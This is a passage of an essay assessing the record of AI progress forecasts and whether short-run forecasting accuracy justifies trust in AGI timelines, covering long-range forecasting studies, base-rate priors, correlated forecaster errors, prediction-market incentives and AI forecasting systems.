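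Older records are also mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and found that, on the simplest summary, the researchers' forecasts were "just right". Forecasts in the Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned showed no sign of bias in either direction when all questions were combined.

Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that AI had not caused widespread job losses, though employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. These forecasts are little help in judging who understands AI best, because sceptics and people who expected AGI by 2030 made the same prediction. Todd himself wrote that most of the economy would "continue pretty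 much as normal for a while".

The heads of AI companies sometimes expected progress too soon. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was true at Anthropic and some of its customers, but it wasn't true of software in general, which is what most people thought he meant. Todd thinks such leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. He offers this as a rough rule in hindsight, so it would need testing on new statements before anyone relied on it.

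The AI 2027 scenario was also slightly too fast overall. Todd cites its authors' estimate that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. But the scenario was too slow on revenue. In it, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic had passed $65 billion by July. AI 2027 describes the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecasts.

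### Was nearly everyone too slow?

The misses are more surprising if they had separate causes. If the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results of the 2022 tournament were correct and the results were independent, the chance of all four occurring was 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about one in 32,000. The experts' probabilities give a chance of about one in 500. But the results were surely related, like the four tests in Metaculus's AGI questions. The chance of all four occurring can be at most that of the least likely one, the Olympiad result, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%.

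The right figures are somewhere between these extremes. At the upper end, bad luck could explain the experts' misses, but the superforecasters' misses would still be hard to explain that way. However, these are the four results the institute chose to highlight.

The newer misses are even more closely connected. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last, so he often made forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable if both seemed equally likely. But once the faster trend continued, those forecasts were bound to be too slow on mathematics, programming and task length. They would all have been too fast if progress had returned to the old trend, so ten misses of this kind are hardly more evidence of a bias than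 one.

The acceleration can't explain all the errors, because forecasters in Steinhardt's contests and the 2022 tournament made their predictions before it began. In 2023, Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, concluded that language models had surprised most experts over the previous two years. Forecasters were therefore surprised at least twice, first by what larger language models could do and then by how much faster progress became after 2024. Superforecasters underestimated progress more than experts did the first time. According to Todd, they and the general public underestimated it the most the second time.

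Knowing about the faster trend didn't always help. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, her forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time looked clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. She first counted this as another miss, but after a closer look decided the result was ambiguous.

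Todd scored most of the panel's forecasts before they were due, which favours his conclusion. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low at any point in the year, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. By July, revenue had passed the superforecasters' $90 billion, so their forecast already counts as too low. Todd's own median was $225 billion for the leading companies combined. He admits that this may prove too optimistic, but in October he could still count it as within his range.

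## Whether a short-run record tells us about AGI dates

The best-known forecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. Trusting their AGI dates because of that record assumes that the same skill works over decades, on an event that has never happened. There is some evidence for this, but not much, and most of the usual reasons for trusting a crowd get weaker as questions take longer to resolve.

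### Forecasts made decades ahead

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy studied old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them. *How feasible is long range forecasting* reports that many were too vague to judge, others were hard to check, and few forecasters had said how confident they were. For example, a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Without a probability or a margin of error, nobody can say whether that forecast was a success.

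Philip Tetlock had collected better data. In 1988 and 1997, he asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. After the 25 years were up, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024). The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

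| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows show the score a forecaster would have received by using the actual frequency of change as the probability for every country. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so beating these scores is an achievement.

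Specialists in nuclear proliferation were slightly more accurate than others at 5 years and still more accurate at 25. Specialists in borders had no advantage over any time range, and errors on their subject grew about two and a half times as fast as errors on proliferation. This suggests that a short-run advantage can last if it comes from knowing the subject. In the 2022 tournament, experts came closer than superforecasters on the first AI results. If AI is like nuclear proliferation, those experts also deserve more trust on AGI dates, but the first results were few and closely related.

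Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and that they chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists could also look for known warning signs, such as an active weapons programme, whereas AGI forecasters have no past cases from which to learn the warning signs.

One event can also reverse a ranking. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the others would have scored better, with a Brier score of 0.73 to the specialists' 0.85. AGI's arrival could likewise reverse today's ranking of forecasters.

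Forecasting websites have more data, but little of it is long-range. Charles Dillon's *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* analyses 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record predictions. Only 3% of them looked more than five years ahead. Those had a better Brier score (0.140) than forecasts for the coming year (0.162), probably because people tend to ask easier questions about the distant future. For example, it is easy to predict that people won't live on Mars in ten years, but it may be hard to predict whether the government will fall this month. Any one question can still become harder to forecast further ahead, even if long-range questions are easier on average.

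Dillon found that Brier scores on 798 Metaculus questions were slightly worse at longer range, at 0.169 compared with 0.151 within a year. The few forecasts made well before the answer was known look worse. By March 2023, Metaculus had eight resolved yes-or-no questions with a forecast from five years earlier, and the Community Prediction scored 0.278 on them. On 13 questions about AI, it scored 0.254 a year ahead. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, but with so few questions, a couple of surprises could explain either result.

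Dillon also found that events happened less often than forecasters on both sites expected, and that the gap was larger for forecasts further ahead. According to a line fitted to PredictionBook forecasts of more than five years, events given a 50% chance happened about 32% of the time. If AGI forecasts were biased in the same way, AGI would have only a one-in-three chance of arriving by the median date. But Dillon advises caution about the fitted lines, and forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. So we don't know whether AGI dates should be moved later, earlier or not at all.

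Forecasters also tend to add up risk too slowly over time. A constant risk of 10% every five years comes to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25 years. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave less for the longer periods than this arithmetic implies. An AGI forecaster who makes the same mistake will have a curve that is too flat after the first few years. (A flattening curve can also be deliberate, if she thinks AGI will come soon or else prove very hard.)

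### An event with no base rate

Good forecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened, then adjust for what is different this time. AGI has never happened, so there is no obvious starting point. Tom Davidson tried to construct one with his semi-informative priors, which give much lower chances than Samotsvety did.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method, which treats each year of AI research since 1956 as an attempt to build AGI. The user chooses a chance of success for the first year, 1/k, and each failure lowers the estimate. In the version Davidson mostly uses, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(k + n) in the next year and m/(k + n + m − 1) within the next m years.

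If the first-year chance is one in 300, the 65 failures up to 2020 leave a chance of 16/380, or 4%, for the sixteen years to 2036. A first-year chance of one in 1,000 gives 1.5%, and one in 100 gives 9%. These match the published range for calendar years. (Epoch AI's summary says that Davidson's best guess for the first attempt is 4%, but that would produce about 15% by 2036, so it has probably confused the input with the result.)

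Davidson estimates the first-year chance by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies and with famous mathematical conjectures. He also tries two other definitions of an attempt.

| One attempt is | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total years of research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the most computing power used on one AI system | 2% | 15% | 25% |

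Davidson's overall central estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because his method deliberately ignores how close AI systems seem to be to AGI. Davidson lists this as a weakness. He thought it made the near-term chances too high in 2021, since AI systems were then far from AGI.

The 8% is still useful for showing how much work the other evidence has to do. The Metaculus crowd's latest curve for general AI reaches 75% in October 2036. Going from 8% to 75% multiplies the odds by about 35. So a forecaster who starts from Davidson's figure must think that what AI has done since is 35 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. If she thinks it is only five times as likely, she should say 30%. (The two definitions of AGI differ, so the 35 is rough.)

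Reasonable people can disagree about that multiplier, and a good record on elections or wars is weak evidence that a forecaster has it right. Forecasters get practice at weighing new evidence on short-run questions, but they usually weigh it against a base rate that everyone accepts, and they learn within months whether they gave the evidence too much weight.

### What a thousand forecasters are worth

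Forecasters of AGI read the same reports and can look up one another's numbers, so their errors are probably related. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding forecasters shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance for a thousand forecasters is 0.5005σ², about the same as the 0.5σ² for two forecasters with unrelated errors.

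In general, n forecasters are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. That number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n is.

| Correlation between errors | 8 forecasters are worth | 1,000 forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009) credits this way of counting to Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. Morrison and Schmittlein's *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) calls the result surprising, because an extra expert whose errors resemble the others' usually adds very little.

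Professional forecasters' errors are often highly correlated. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) uses a survey of American economic forecasters that goes back to 1968. Averaging more forecasts reduced the squared error, mostly within the first five, until it levelled off at about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and 60% for inflation. By the formula above, those levels imply correlations of roughly 0.8 and 0.6, so averaging any number of these economists reduces squared error less than averaging two independent ones would.

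Nobody can measure the correlation between forecasters' errors on AGI dates without an outcome to compare the forecasts with. Their disagreement doesn't reveal it, because an error they all share doesn't make their answers differ. Magnus and Vasnev (2023), in *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast*, warn that ignoring correlation can make the range around a pooled forecast much too narrow. For Samotsvety's 30% chance of AGI by 2030, the conventional 95% interval was about 24% to 37%. If half of the variance in each member's error was shared, the interval should have been about 15% to 46%.

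AGI forecasters may have less correlated errors than economists, because they disagree so much, even after months of debate in the 2022 tournament. Pooling forecasts still removes the random part of the error. In Tetlock's data, it helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead, which were the noisiest.

Adding a different crowd can improve an estimate more than enlarging the same one. If the errors of a large crowd's members have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the crowd's average is about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasters, and doubling the crowd's size adds almost nothing. Averaging it with a second such crowd, whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the first's, raises the equivalent number of independent forecasters to nearly three. This is a good reason to consult AI Impacts' researchers and the LEAP panel as well as Metaculus, even though each may be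 less accurate on its own.

### Who chooses to forecast AGI

Most people never forecast AGI, and those who do are usually interested in the subject. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to spend time on it, which probably makes the dates on an open site earlier. Surveys can err toward later dates, as AI Impacts suspects of its own.

People also choose whether to keep forecasting. PredictionBook users who made more than 100 predictions had an average Brier score of 0.153, while those who made only one had 0.245, barely better than always answering 50%. The frequent users' last 50 predictions scored no better than their first 50. They may have moved on to harder questions, since they improved a little relative to other people answering the same questions. But they were already much better than the one-time users when they started, so the gap probably comes more from who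 stays than from practice.

When PredictionBook users with fewer than five predictions gave an event an 80% to 90% chance, it happened only 50% to 60% of the time. Such overconfidence matters for a famous question about AGI, which attracts people who have never forecast anything else.

Samotsvety's five members from outside the effective altruism movement put the chance of transformation by AI within 20 years at 26%, compared with 32% for the whole team. This is some evidence that belonging to the movement doesn't have a very large effect on forecasts. A moderate effect is still possible, because the members' answers varied so much that a gap of up to about 20 points between the five and the other six could easily be chance.

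The short-run record also can't show how being interested in AI affects forecasts, because all eleven forecasters had chosen to answer. Testing that would require comparing them with forecasters of similar skill who had no interest in the subject. The closest available comparison is with the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were far more sceptical. They may also have known less about AI, so this comparison doesn't separate bias from knowledge. An organiser could separate the two better by choosing skilled forecasters at random and paying all of them to study AI for a month before answering.

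### Decades until the payout

Forecasters have less reason to work hard on an AGI forecast than on one that will be scored next month. If AGI arrives in the 2040s, a forecaster may have lost interest in forecasting, or died, before she gets her score. On Metaculus, the AGI questions also cover such a long range of dates that she can gain or lose only a few points if AGI arrives soon.

Another problem with markets is that they tie up traders' money. At 5% interest, a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth about 61 cents today, because 1/1.05¹⁰ is 0.61. Consider a market on whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2036, with "yes" at 20 cents and "no" at 80 cents. Lena thinks the true chance of "yes" is 5%. If she buys "no", she can expect 95 cents in ten years for her 80, a return of 1.7% a year. She would earn more by leaving the money in the bank, so she doesn't trade and the price stays at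 20 cents. She would buy "no" only if it cost less than 58 cents, so "yes" could rise to 42 cents before she corrected it.

This hurts people betting on "no" more than those betting on "yes", because the market can pay "yes" as soon as AGI arrives but can't pay "no" until the deadline. Long-dated markets may therefore make an early AGI look more likely than traders believe it is. But anyone who expects AGI to make money worthless, or to kill everyone, has no reason to buy "yes", which distorts the market in the other direction.

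Traders can avoid the wait by selling early, and an exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money it holds. But a trader who plans to sell next year is forecasting next year's price, which depends on what other traders think of AGI then.

Manifold's *AGI When?* uses play money, so users don't give up interest they could have earned on real money. But their supply is limited, and they can't use what they put into a market about the 2040s on one that resolves next month. The market resolves to the year in which a system exists that could pass a demanding Turing test. Its final answer, 2049, also covers every later year. One user who hadn't realised this worried about losing everything if AGI came in 2051.

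The year at the top of Manifold's page is an average, not a median. A trader once noticed that it was 2031 even though the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier. The average has no clear meaning because it counts "2049 or later" as 2049, so it isn't comparable to a Metaculus median.

Metaculus doesn't tie up anyone's money, so interest rates don't push its dates either way. Its weakness is that forecasters have little reason to put in effort. People often forecast reasonably well for little reward, so this may matter less than it seems. Tetlock's nuclear specialists answered anonymously, spent about a minute on each country, and still beat the base rates. I expect weak incentives to make AGI forecasts stale and careless more than systematically early or late.

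### Leading with the year of 10% probability

Some people want headlines to lead with the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of having arrived, rather than the median. Governments and households prepare for disasters much less likely than that, and a country that needs five years to get ready can't wait until the median year to start. The 10% year is also much earlier than the median. AI Impacts' 2023 survey put 10% at 2027 and 50% at 2047, and Samotsvety's forecast from the same year put them at 2026 and 2041. The medians are six years apart but the 10% years are only one year apart, so leading with the 10% year would also have made the forecasters seem to agree more.

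The early end of a curve is its least reliable part, because forecasters may accept whatever shape the sliders give it and because it depends heavily on the pooling rule. For Ruth and Karl, the choice of pooling rule changed the chance of AGI by 2030 about fivefold without moving the median date.

A 10% year is also easy to misunderstand. If the forecast is right, there is a 90% chance that the year will end without AGI, and many people will then say the forecasters were wrong. Samotsvety's 10% year is 2026, so people may be saying this about its forecast within months.

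Stating the chance by a fixed date, such as "30% by 2030", seems better than either headline. It gives the risk of early AGI directly and is easy to compare between updates. It can also be scored soon after the date passes, which gives the forecaster a reason to be careful. The figure still depends on the pooling rule, so the publisher should say which one it used.

### AI forecasters

By 2026, people were no longer clearly the best forecasters on ordinary questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, describes systems that guide a general model such as Claude or ChatGPT through a long research process. In the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty short-run questions, people took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third. The essay calls this a statistical tie, and the gap between bots and professionals was also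 narrow in Metaculus's own spring tournament. The owner of one system says it turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, but trading profits also depend on speed and the ability to watch hundreds of markets at once.

Much less is known about their long-range forecasts. The essay's author asked FutureSearch's system whether Americans would catch half as many colds and other respiratory infections by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their close agreement suggests that random error is small, but all three could have drawn on much the same published material, and nobody can score them until 2040.

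The forecast about colds also depends on an implicit forecast about AI. FutureSearch's system wrote that halving infections would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the early 2030s, and thinks it would then have a 20% chance of halving infections by 2040, should put the overall chance at 10% or more, which is higher than the system's forecast. Many other questions about the 2040s also depend on AGI, so an AI forecaster that is wrong about AGI will tend to be wrong about all of them at once.

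AI forecasters solve some of the problems with human forecasters. They can keep forecasting however long a question takes to be scored, and they could update an AGI forecast every day at low cost. But a crowd of bots built on the same few models may provide only as much information as very few independent forecasters.

Language models might also make it possible to test long-range forecasting without waiting decades. A developer could train a model only on text written before 2000, ask it about the next 25 years and score the answers immediately. The developer would have to keep every later document out of the training data, and there is much less text from before 2000. The questions would also all cover the same 25 years, so one unexpected event, such as the pandemic, could make many of the answers wrong at once.
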